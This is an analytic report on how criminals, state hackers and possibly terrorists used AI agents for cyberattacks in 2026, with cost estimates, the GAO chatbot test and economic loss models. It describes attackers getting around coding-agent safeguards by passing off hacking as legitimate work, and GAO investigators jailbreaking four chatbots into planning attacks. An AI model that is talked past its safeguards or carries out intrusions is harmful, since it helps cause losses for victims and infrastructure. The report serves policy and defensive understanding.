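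The same report covered an August campaign against hundreds of organisations that used PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The attackers used language models to test known vulnerabilities and compile lists of targets. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* appears to describe the same campaign, drawing on the operator's exposed files. The files record failed attempts, repairs to the code, repeated waves of attacks and interruptions by the user, so a person was apparently supervising at least some of the work.

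Many AI-written exploits failed, and the automated attacks left traces that could make them easier to detect. Vanderlee expected the larger number of targets to make up for any fall in the success rate.

### A hundred companies for about $5,000

The clearest figures on cost come from the case of a Chinese-speaking hacker who used Cairn, an open-source system in which teams of AI agents work on a problem together. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found about two dozen Cairn installations that people were using maliciously and had left visible on the internet. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, which carried the Reuters investigation, described what Fagerland saw.

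The hacker started the AI agents on 25 September 2026 with fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions. The agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, mostly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and got into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. Successful break-ins typically took around 23 hours. A hundred of them would total 2,300 hours, more than a year of 40-hour weeks, but the agents finished in under a month because many could work at once.

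Fagerland put the cost at roughly $5,000 in tokens. This works out as follows:

- $5,000 ÷ 1,200 sites = about $4 for each site attacked
- $5,000 ÷ 100 companies = at most $50 for each company breached, including the cost of the failures

The Ritz Herald's *One Hacker, $5,000, More Than 100 Breaches* gave similar figures from NorForge, with an average cost of about $5 per task and a success rate of around 10%. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* noted that the $50 is an estimate, not a confirmed bill.

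The calculation also omits much of what the attacks cost the hacker. It leaves out the servers that ran the agents, any service that hid where the attacks came from, and the hacker's own time, including setting up the system and checking its results. It also leaves out the cost of turning access into money, which may include paying accomplices and laundering the proceeds. If these costs came to ten times the token bill, the total would be $55,000, or about $550 per company. That would still be cheap if some of the companies had enough worth stealing.

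The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the hacker had reached a separate site with only product support information. The farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the engine manufacturer Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site run by a supplier. Two smaller businesses also confirmed they had been hacked. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any. TechRadar reported that the hacker wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems that could later be used to steal money, so any profit might not yet have been visible.

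The campaign exploited well-known types of flaw, many of them documented more than a decade ago. Even so, Fagerland was impressed by how the agents dealt with setbacks. When they found no weakness in one large company's main application, they searched for related systems, found a control panel and worked for hours on a subtle flaw in it.

Fagerland also watched other Cairn users. One stole a large collection of credit card data, and another tried to make agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange. ARTEX, the attack tool behind the FBI's November warning, could be used in a similar way. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026), a summary of research by the security company Check Point, describes one campaign in which ARTEX's agents produced more than 400,000 messages across 292 targets (about 1,400 per target), with no instructions from the attacker after the initial setup.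 The agents still made mistakes, and the experts quoted in the article thought good basic security was enough to keep companies safe for now.

In October, an autonomous agent also attacked OpenCode, a coding platform, for 48 hours. Forlini (2026) reported in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that the attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of OpenCode's users and spent their money, up to $1,700 in some cases.

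The strongest claim of autonomy concerns a ransomware attack by an operator that the security company Sysdig named JADEPUFFER. According to the newsletter themondaybrief, Sysdig believes this was the first ransomware operation that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. If so, it went further than the automation Google described in November, because a ransomware attack continues after the break-in. But the claim that no person steered the later stages rests on Sysdig's own reading of the evidence.

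### Counting the attacks

Individual cases cannot show how common these attacks are. Based on 2025 data, CrowdStrike reported that criminals were using agentic AI "though not yet at scale" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Attacks Skirt Corporate Defenses With AI, Cloud Intrusions*). It later observed roughly 45 attacks by agents in September 2026 and 126 in October up to about the 29th, 2.8 times as many. CrowdStrike gave these figures to the news site CyberScoop, and The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) repeated them. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) had reported 26 over an earlier 30-day period.

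These totals do not measure the number of criminals, because they include state hackers and one operator can attack many organisations. CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, a group it links to China, had used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in 11 days of October. That is more than the October total, so CrowdStrike evidently does not count every target as an attack. The rise could come from more attackers, more attacks by each attacker, or CrowdStrike getting better at recognising agents. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* listed signs of ARTEX that CrowdStrike had published for defenders, which make it easier to find more cases.

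*Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports a much broader figure from CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, who claimed in December that AI now assists in nearly half of the attacks the company follows. An attack could count as "AI-assisted" because a chatbot polished the phishing email, so the figure is weak evidence of how many attacks an agent ran. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is right, the share of attacks labelled AI-assisted partly depends on how often investigators can detect the assistance.

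### How far to trust the records

AI companies have the most direct evidence of what a model did, but only for their own users. Anthropic can read a banned customer's requests to Claude, but it has no such record of what the same person asked DeepSeek or of what happened on a victim's network after the model answered. Anthropic may appear in so many of these cases partly because it publishes its findings, so the number of cases does not show that criminals prefer Claude.

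Security companies can see more of what happens to victims, but they also sell defenses against the attacks. In a press release launching a product that imitates AI attackers, CrowdStrike (2026) cited its finding that an agent had copied 726 databases "with no human at the keyboard." The finding may well be accurate, but the company has a commercial reason to choose its most alarming cases and describe them in the most alarming terms.

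Much of the best detail comes from systems or files that attackers carelessly left exposed. NorForge, CrowdStrike, Unit 42 and Blackpoint all learned how campaigns worked this way. These records are more reliable than guesses based on a script's style, because they show the instructions and the agents' actions. But investigators can learn little from them about attackers who protect their servers. Those attackers may be more skilled and use AI differently.

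Agents' reports of success also need checking. CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that Vapor Panda had compromised about 140 organisations, a figure that includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside the networks of nine of them. The agents ran more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person typing, but Vapor Panda's operator still gave them instructions during the campaign. In the Cairn case, Reuters strengthened the evidence by identifying and contacting victims, but most did not reply.

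The records contain good evidence that AI makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper, but weaker evidence that it has created new ones. The criminal zero-day from May is the best candidate for a new attack, though investigators inferred the AI's part in it, and the planned attack may never have worked.

### Which models the criminals used

None of the models identified in these cases was an early release when the criminals used it. Several attackers used Claude Code, a generally available product, after getting around its safeguards, in some cases by passing the work off as legitimate. Others used DeepSeek's models, which are open-weight and also cheap to use through the company's own service. Check Point found that attackers using ARTEX often chose cheaper Chinese models.

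| Case | Model or product | How available it was | Who attests to the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations | Claude Code | Generally available | Anthropic |
| Attacks on 600 firewalls | DeepSeek and Claude | Open-weight and generally available | Amazon |
| Criminal zero-day | Unknown, probably not Gemini | Unknown | Google |
| Aur0ra | Cursor, underlying model unclear | Generally available product | Gambit Security, CloudSek and Reuters |
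| CrowdStrike's four campaigns | Claude, mostly through Claude Code | Generally available | CrowdStrike |
| Credential theft in six hours | An AI coding chatbot | Unknown | Google |
| exploit_agent | Several, both local and external | Mixed or unknown | Google |
| Cairn campaign | Probably Claude Code with a DeepSeek model | Generally available tool, open-weight model | NorForge, with some victims confirmed by Reuters |

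The hacker in the Cairn case used Claude Code, a program that sends requests to a model and can be connected to models other than Claude. If the hacker connected it to DeepSeek, as the names in the Cairn dashboards suggested, Anthropic would not have seen the requests and could not have stopped them by closing an account. NorForge did not confirm the DeepSeek connection, and Reuters described the campaign as using a mixture of Claude and DeepSeek.

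The table includes no early releases, but that is only weak evidence that criminals cannot get them. Few people had access to the strongest previews, and Anthropic's study of banned accounts ended in March 2026, before the company announced Mythos Preview. Investigators could not identify the model behind the May zero-day, the case in which a stronger model would have been most useful.

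## What terrorist groups could do and have done

Terrorists can get the same coding agents and open-weight models as criminals, but there is no well-documented public case of a terrorist group using AI for a destructive cyberattack. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October, treats the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists as a future event. A smaller attack could have gone unreported, or investigators could have mistaken it for ordinary crime.

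People also sometimes suspect terrorism where there is none. In late 2026, outages cut off Microsoft email in 70 countries and stopped all air traffic in the United States, and conspiracy theories spread about coordinated cyberterrorism. American officials blamed rushed software updates, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which relayed a Financial Times article.

Before AI, terrorist groups were known online mainly for publicity. Atlantic Council's *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI* describes how Islamic State spread its message through social media and how al-Qaeda's branch in the Arabian Peninsula published *Inspire*, an English-language magazine that mixed propaganda with instructions. Neither required breaking into a network. Much of what terrorists have done with AI continues this work. In an article on Islamic State for the Hudson Institute, an American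 think tank, Broekaret and Clarke listed propaganda, chatbots that help radicalise people, and the planning of operations. CSIS, another American think tank, predicted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that AI's effect on terrorism would be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

### Interviews with former Boko Haram members

Some of the most direct evidence comes from interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in northeast Nigeria, in summer 2025 and early 2026. The interviewer reported in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the group had used major frontier systems since 2023 to improve its weapons and tactics, study failed attacks and protect its own operations. A former commander said that AI "gives you accuracy," whereas "trial and error can kill you."

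Former members may misremember or exaggerate, and they can't know how the same operations would have gone without AI. The interviewer acknowledged that none of the cases had matched the scale of the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts warn about. Still, the interviews are good evidence that a terrorist group wanted AI's help and kept using it for years.

All the uses the interviewer listed supported physical fighting or the group's own security. The same article mentions a more technical case, in which the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, used Claude Code to write software for a rocket. This is different from breaking into a network, but the Houthis evidently had access to the same coding agent that criminals have used for hacking.

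Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested more than 130 models on requests that a terrorist might make, and three in five failed its safety standard, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. But it reported no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. The interviews suggest that this finding could miss some use, because a group can use a chatbot for years without leaving any public trace. The test measured only whether a model would answer, so it doesn't show whether anyone could act on the answer.

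### What the GAO test showed

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help someone plan an attack, without the developers' knowledge. Investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about killing many people with a bomb and the other two to a scenario about causing economic harm by attacking the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

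All four chatbots' safeguards reacted to the requests, for example by refusing them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques and obtained a plan from each chatbot in under 12 hours. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and found them largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended.

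The test did not measure uplift. GAO said that the information was not new, but that the chatbots assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months. GAO did not give anyone the same task with only a search engine, so it could not show how much of the time saved was due to AI. MeriTalk reported that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. Some of the chatbots' answers contained errors, such as inaccurate maps.

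GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare the chatbots. The results may also be out of date. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 of the responses and said that the model generally refused more of them or offered safer alternatives. GAO did not verify this in its report.

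None of the four plans involved hacking, including the two against the electrical grid. The GAO test and the Boko Haram interviews both concern physical attacks. The interviews are evidence of intent, and the test is evidence that safeguards on widely used products failed, but neither shows that a terrorist group could carry out a cyberattack. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a separate assessment published the same month, gives two examples of AI-assisted cyberattacks in its summary and attributes neither to terrorists.

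The test may understate the danger from hacking in one respect. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that a chatbot cannot go to the store for an attacker. In a physical attack, people still have to do everything after the planning, and each step gives the police a chance to notice them. In cybersecurity, Walsh said, agents are already "doing the thing". Once its safeguards are bypassed, a hacking agent can carry out much of the attack itself.

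### Why machinery is harder to attack than data

Damaging physical equipment through a computer is harder than copying a database, partly because industrial sites differ so much. Two waterworks may use controllers from different manufacturers, and even identical controllers run programs written for a particular site, so an attack that works at one may do nothing at the other. A gang with an exploit for a common Windows flaw can reuse it against thousands of companies, but someone attacking industrial sites may have to repeat much of the work for each one.

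The attacker also has to understand the physical process. A control system may hold hundreds of values whose names only the staff understand, and the attacker must work out which ones matter and how the plant will respond if they change. Someone who changes settings at random is more likely to set off an alarm or stop production than to destroy anything.

Even an attacker who understands the process has to get past safety systems. Many plants have separate controllers that shut equipment down when a reading becomes dangerous. Some protections, such as relief valves that open when pressure gets too high, don't use a computer. Operators may also notice a problem and take over by hand.

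Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear programme in 2009, shows how much work it can take to overcome these obstacles. According to Antena 3, the operation took years to prepare, and its planners built a physical replica of Iran's centrifuge systems to test the worm. Few terrorist groups could afford a comparable project or keep one secret for that long.

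Robert Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, thinks AI makes some of this work easier. He told the Financial Times that hacking groups can now use language models to read equipment manuals and study past accidents. This helps most with understanding the process, which used to require an engineer or long study. Manuals don't show how a particular plant has connected its equipment, but if the attacker has already stolen the plant's drawings and maintenance records, a model can search them quickly.

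AI does much less to reduce the need for testing. A model can predict how a plant will react, but without a replica the attacker can check that prediction only by trying the attack on the real plant, where a mistake may alert the staff. AI also cannot stop a relief valve from opening.

The strongest test results on industrial systems come from two imitations, AISI's Cooling Tower range and Dragos's mock power plant. These results suggest that attackers no longer need a rare specialist at every step to get into industrial systems, but they are weaker evidence that a model could cause lasting damage at an unfamiliar plant whose safety systems are working.

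Lee also pointed out that industrial systems are often poorly protected because they used to be so hard to attack. If AI reduces that difficulty faster than operators improve their defences, sites that were safe because few people understood them could become exposed. He thought the overall threat was less serious than people like to imagine but worse than most realise.

Stopping a plant is easier than destroying it, and stopping it may be enough for a terrorist group. An intruder can lock operators out of their computers without understanding all of the plant's equipment, and operators may shut the plant down themselves if they cannot trust the readings on their screens. Antena 3 lists attacks on supermarket freezers in Europe and on the control systems of American water companies among the hacking incidents of 2026, so some attackers are already reaching this kind of equipment.

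### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

Stephen Casper and colleagues conducted a pre-mortem of AI-enabled terrorism, in which they imagined that a major attack had happened and worked backwards to find mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could have caused it. Casper explained in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that they counted an attack as major if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that hurt no one could therefore count as major if it disrupted enough businesses. Some AI laws use similar thresholds.

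Casper said that developers could not make a model as useful as possible without also enabling some harm, and recommended limiting dangerous abilities through training, for example by removing some biological research from the training data. This would be harder for hacking, which draws on the same programming skill that developers want to sell. Preventing cyberattacks would therefore depend more on the other measures Casper described: training models to refuse, monitoring requests and answers, and watching for suspicious users.

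Casper thought a closed model with all of these protections could be very secure, and said no known attack defeated the full set when developers applied it well. GAO's investigators, however, used common techniques to get past the safeguards of all four chatbots. Both could be right if the companies had not applied their strongest protections to requests about ordinary weapons. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argued that developers should take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. If protection varies this much by subject, a company's success at blocking questions about pathogens is weak evidence that its model would refuse to help hack a waterworks.

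Distributors such as Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, decide which altered models to host. Casper said that anyone could find 15,000 models there whose makers had removed the safeguards. Such a model may answer every question and still be too weak to complete an intrusion, so the cyber threat depends more on how capable the best of these models are than on how many there are.

Casper thought governments should try to make catastrophic incidents rarer and easier to endure, since he did not expect all of them to be prevented. Making cyberattacks easier to endure might mean ensuring that a waterworks can run by hand or a hospital can restore its records from a copy the intruder cannot reach. These precautions would help regardless of who the attacker was or which model they used.

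The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack might happen. In his interview about the paper, Casper predicted that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. His prediction covers many possible attacks, but it would be wrong if terrorists used a closed model with good safeguards.

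Casper said that attackers might not need models much stronger than Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol to launch cyberattacks on important companies or infrastructure with large swarms of agents. He described models at that level as superhuman at finding vulnerabilities and at persistent attacks. But Sol failed every run on AISI's hardened network, so his claim is more plausible for poorly protected targets, which, if Lee is right, include many industrial sites. Casper saw credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", but he did not identify a group preparing such an attack.

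### Would a terrorist group choose hacking?

A terrorist group that wants disruption can stop once it has deleted its victim's files. It does not need to negotiate a ransom or launder money, which expose a ransomware gang to arrest. If it plans to claim responsibility, it has less reason to fear being identified after the attack. Its members can also work from another country, without carrying a weapon or recruiting someone willing to die.

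AI also reduces the need for skilled hackers. Terrorists with the same access to company websites as the hacker in the Cairn case could have tried to destroy data instead of looking for ways to make money. However, one of those sites held only product support information, and deleting it would not have caused fear. An agent that picks the sites that are easiest to break into may miss the targets a terrorist group cares about.

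The history of computer worms, programs that spread themselves from one machine to another, suggests that lack of skill has held some attackers back. According to GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, better security has made major worm attacks much harder, and states carried out the recent ones. Many actors would probably take advantage if AI lowered the skill required, according to the same paper. A worm could suit a group that wants widespread damage and does not care who is harmed. But even a capable group might hesitate because the worm could also harm its own supporters.

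The main argument for doubting that terrorists will adopt AI is that they already have methods that work. Guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade, according to Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026), which summarised the CSIS study. Groups work under pressure with little money, and testing new technology gives intelligence agencies more chances to detect or infiltrate them. But the former Boko Haram commander valued AI for reducing trial and error, which could reduce that risk. This advantage may not carry over to hacking, where an AI agent often learns by making attempts that defenders can see.

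Using a company's model could also expose the plot before the attack, because the developer can read the requests and alert the authorities. An open-weight model would avoid this, but the group would need the equipment to run it and someone to maintain it.

Hacking may also be a poor way to spread fear. A bombing is obviously deliberate, but the outages of late 2026 showed how easily people can confuse a cyberattack with a bad software update. A group might have trouble proving that it caused a blackout, and another group could claim one that was an accident. Disruption that lasted for weeks or endangered hospital patients would be harder to dismiss, but it would also take more skill and effort to cause.

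*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that many predicted uses of AI remain hypothetical and that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Attack agents are now cheap, and anyone can download and modify some of them, but they still fail often and need supervision. Terrorists have seldom had to build such technology. Islamic State adopted social media and Hezbollah adopted drones after others had developed them. Criminals could likewise improve attack agents in ways that later make them useful to terrorists.

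## How intrusions become economic damage

Some intrusions cost their victims almost nothing, while others stop factories and cause losses at thousands of businesses. The cost depends on what the attacker takes, how long the victim cannot operate and how many other organisations rely on the victim. AI can change some of these factors, but several of the most expensive attacks on record did not require it.

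### What makes up a loss

The most direct loss is what the attacker takes. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, then the largest theft of its kind (Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era*). Ransoms are usually much smaller. Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, paid about $4.4 million in 2021 to a gang that had locked its office computers.

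The damage from the Colonial attack spread because people lost confidence in the fuel supply. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and drivers who feared a shortage rushed to fill their tanks. The Federal Reserve (2022) described this as a run on gas stations, with effects well beyond the original shock to fuel distribution. Customers could also start a run on a healthy bank if they could not tell which banks an attacker had breached.

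Halted operations often cost far more than a ransom. The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for about five weeks after an attack at the end of August 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that grades cyber incidents, put the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion and the number of affected organisations at more than 5,000. The carmaker bore over half of this cost, and much of the rest fell on dealers and on suppliers that had nobody to sell parts to. The estimate assumed that a full recovery would take until January 2026, so a slower restart would have raised it.

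The NotPetya attack shows how expensive recovery can be. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid the malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their data even if they paid. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, and put its total loss at $250 million to $300 million. Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, confirmed an American government estimate of more than $10 billion in losses for all victims.

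The 2017 and 2021 attacks happened before AI agents could hack, and nobody has shown that the 2025 attackers needed AI to break into Bybit or Jaguar Land Rover.

These parts are easy to double-count, because a supplier's lost sale to Jaguar Land Rover is also money that the carmaker did not spend. Theft moves wealth to a new owner, whereas a shutdown reduces output, even if the factory makes up some of it later. Two attacks that each "cost a billion dollars" may therefore do very different amounts of harm to the economy.

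### Attempts, success and loss per success

The expected loss from cyberattacks is the average over many possible versions of the same year. In its simplest form:

expected loss = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × average loss per success

Suppose gangs try to break into companies 1,000 times a year, succeed in 1% of attempts, and cause $500,000 of damage with each success. The expected loss is $5 million a year, from ten intrusions. If AI let them make ten times as many attempts and doubled their success rate, they would succeed 200 times. The expected loss would rise to $100 million, provided each intrusion still did as much damage.

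AI most clearly increases the number of attempts, because an agent can attack a website for a few dollars. Its effect on the success rate is less certain. Agents can retry and adapt, but many AI-written exploits have failed, and defenders can use the same models to fix flaws.

The loss per success could rise or fall. A stronger model might get further into a bank's network or pick out the most damaging files. But cheap agents make it worthwhile to attack small businesses, which have less to lose. In the example, suppose all 9,000 extra attempts target businesses that would each lose only $50,000 from an intrusion. The original 1,000 attempts now lead to 20 intrusions and $10 million in losses, while the extra ones lead to 180 intrusions and $9 million in losses. Intrusions rise twentyfold, but total losses rise less than fourfold, from $5 million to $19 million.

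### When many firms depend on one supplier

Two groups of companies can have the same expected loss but face very different dangers. If 1,000 firms each have an independent 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year, their combined expected loss is $100 million. If they instead all depend on one supplier that has a 1% chance of a failure costing each firm $10 million, the expected loss is still $100 million, but it comes as a 1% chance of losing $10 billion at once.

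| | Independent risks | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Loss in most years | $40 million to $170 million | Nothing |
| Chance of a $10 billion loss in a year | Practically zero | 1% |

An insurer with $1 billion could pay the claims from the independent firms in almost any year. With the shared supplier, it would usually pay nothing, but about once a century it would owe ten times what it had. If AI doubled the supplier's risk to 2%, that loss would happen about once every 50 years.

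The $10 billion figure may also be too low, because it leaves out the extra losses a firm suffers when other firms are down too. A shop whose payment system fails can normally send customers to a cash machine, but not if the same failure has stopped the cash machines.

Accidents have already shown how such failures spread. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted services across many countries. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated the direct loss to America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion and expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of it. The Financial Stability Board speech *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* describes a later Google Cloud failure in London that interrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the financial company Revolut and affected several other institutions.

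An attacker who got into such a supplier could cause the same disruption deliberately and try to prolong it. NotPetya began this way, with one supplier's update. AI could make such attacks more likely by finding a flaw in a product that thousands of firms use.

Estimates for a worst case vary widely. In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London, working with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, estimated that an attack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. This is a weighted average of three scenarios, with losses from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. All three assume that the attack succeeds and disrupts business around the world, so the figure does not account for how likely such an attack is. The estimate also predates the AI models that regulators are now worried about.

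### Warnings from financial authorities

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In August 2026 he warned G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that frontier AI may be able to alter the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. He feared that this could undermine confidence across the financial system, especially because so many firms rely on a few outside providers.

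The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability* reported that Bailey had called cyber risk the most immediate concern for the global financial system. The Financial Stability Board's press release (2026) supports a narrower reading, that cyber risk is the most immediate of the concerns about frontier AI. It also warns at length about debt, high share prices and the Middle East conflict.

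Bailey told financial firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*. He also wanted them able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", or rebuild computers from scratch, as Maersk had to. This would reduce the loss from each successful attack even if nobody could reduce the number of attempts.

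He also expected AI to force firms to patch faster, which could cause problems if their testing could not keep up. The CrowdStrike outage suggests that a rushed update to a widely used product could do some of the damage it was meant to prevent.

In May, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury also urged financial firms to strengthen their ability to prevent, detect and contain attacks that use AI. The European Central Bank told eurozone banks to present plans by 31 October for dealing with the threat. Bailey's argument about shared providers does not depend on AI, and the Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* had already described how relying on common technologies could affect many firms at once. Supervisors have to prepare for rare disasters, so their warnings are weak evidence that one is likely.

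### The "limited window" letter

On 27 August, four days before the FSB published Bailey's letter, more than 100 organisations signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They wrote that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that organisations had only months to prepare, though OpenAI's letter gives no date for the window closing.

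The signatories wanted every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and governments to pay to defend essential services that lack staff or money. They also wanted AI companies to provide model access, training and "significant funding". The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) pointed out that the signatories did not commit to a particular sum.

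Many of the signatories sell AI models or security products, so they would profit if organisations followed this advice. But OpenAI's list also includes Citi, Visa, Mastercard and Zurich Insurance, which would have to pay for some of the damage. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the letter as advertising. The signatories predicted more attempted attacks, and better ones, but did not estimate how much money anyone would lose.

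### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance published its preliminary findings on 3 November, and The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) described how the hackers had worked their way in:

- In June, an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned about his job and his colleagues.
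- In September, the hackers offered another employee a fake job interview and tricked him into downloading a coding assignment that contained malware.
- On 20 October, they used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices. On one of these they found permission to run new software on Binance's systems.
- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a script that attacked the wallets where Binance kept its cryptocurrency.

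The hackers took more than 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets in four minutes, according to Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026). They had also found a way to keep moving some funds after Binance stopped withdrawals.

Binance described its internal AI tool as part of how the hackers got in, which is different from AI carrying out the attack. If a company lets an AI assistant read files and run commands on employees' computers, an intruder who can give the assistant instructions can do some of the same things, as with a hijacked remote-support program. In the Cairn campaign, by contrast, the AI agents looked for weaknesses and decided what to try next. Keeping frontier models away from the Binance hackers would not have stopped them from misusing the company's own tool, though limiting what the tool was allowed to do might have.

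Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, told Yaffe-Bellany and Volz that North Korea's hackers could have carried out this attack before AI. He added that AI tools now allow many more people to attempt such thefts, but that is a prediction about other attacks, and the Binance case provides little evidence for it.

The FBI said on 31 October that North Korea was responsible for the theft, through a group the FBI calls TraderTraitor. Two companies that trace cryptocurrency, Chainalysis and TRM Labs, also blamed North Korea. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the accusation "absurd rhetoric", according to Boston 25 News' *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*. President Trump said that "we don't know if it's North Korea". If the FBI is right, the theft was a state operation, though with a criminal's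 motive, so it is weaker evidence of what an ordinary gang could do.

Binance suspended withdrawals for about 48 hours. When withdrawals resumed, customers took out a net $4.72 billion, about 3% of the assets on the platform, according to IBTimes UK's *North Korea Says FBI's Binance Heist Claim Is 'Absurd Rhetoric'*. Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026) reported that Bitcoin fell by nearly 5% and Binance's own currency, BNB, by almost 10%. Confidence mostly held, probably in part because Binance had set aside enough money to cover the whole loss. Few exchanges could have done that, and the same theft might have bankrupted a smaller one.

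### Whether more intrusions mean proportionally more loss

Past losses have been too uneven for the number of intrusions to reliably predict the total damage. TRM Labs estimated that hackers linked to North Korea had stolen $7.4 billion in 2026 by early November, according to Financial Express' *'Political provocation': North Korea hits back at FBI's $6B Binance hack allegations*. If this total includes the Binance theft, that one attack made up about 85% of it. Binance says it also stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks during the year. Another theft on this scale would nearly double the total, while a hundred more intrusions into small online shops would barely change it.

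Ransom payments have fallen while attacks increased. Chainalysis counted about $814 million in payments in 2024, down from $1.25 billion in 2023. It found that attacks rose in the second half of 2024 but payments fell, which suggests that fewer victims were paying.

Criminals also have to launder what they steal. Binance said about $2.85 billion of the stolen funds had been frozen or intercepted, which would leave the thieves with about $3.5 billion. Companies that issue digital coins can block some transfers, and the FBI asked others to refuse transactions linked to the thieves. But Chainalysis saw thousands of transactions in a short period and concluded that the thieves were probably using automation to hide the money's trail. An ordinary script could do this without AI, but the automation suggests that the need to launder money may limit large thefts less than it used to.

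A ransomware gang faces other limits. It has to convince each victim that the threat is real and agree on a price, and the victim must have the money. A model can write to 200 companies at once, but that doesn't help the gang collect from a bankrupt clinic. Gangs that attack the same company compete for the same money. Stolen data may also sell for less as more of it reaches the market.

These limits reduce criminals' earnings more than their victims' losses. A clinic that refuses to pay may still have to close for weeks while it rebuilds its systems. Lower earnings should discourage some criminals from attacking, though less so when attempts are cheap.

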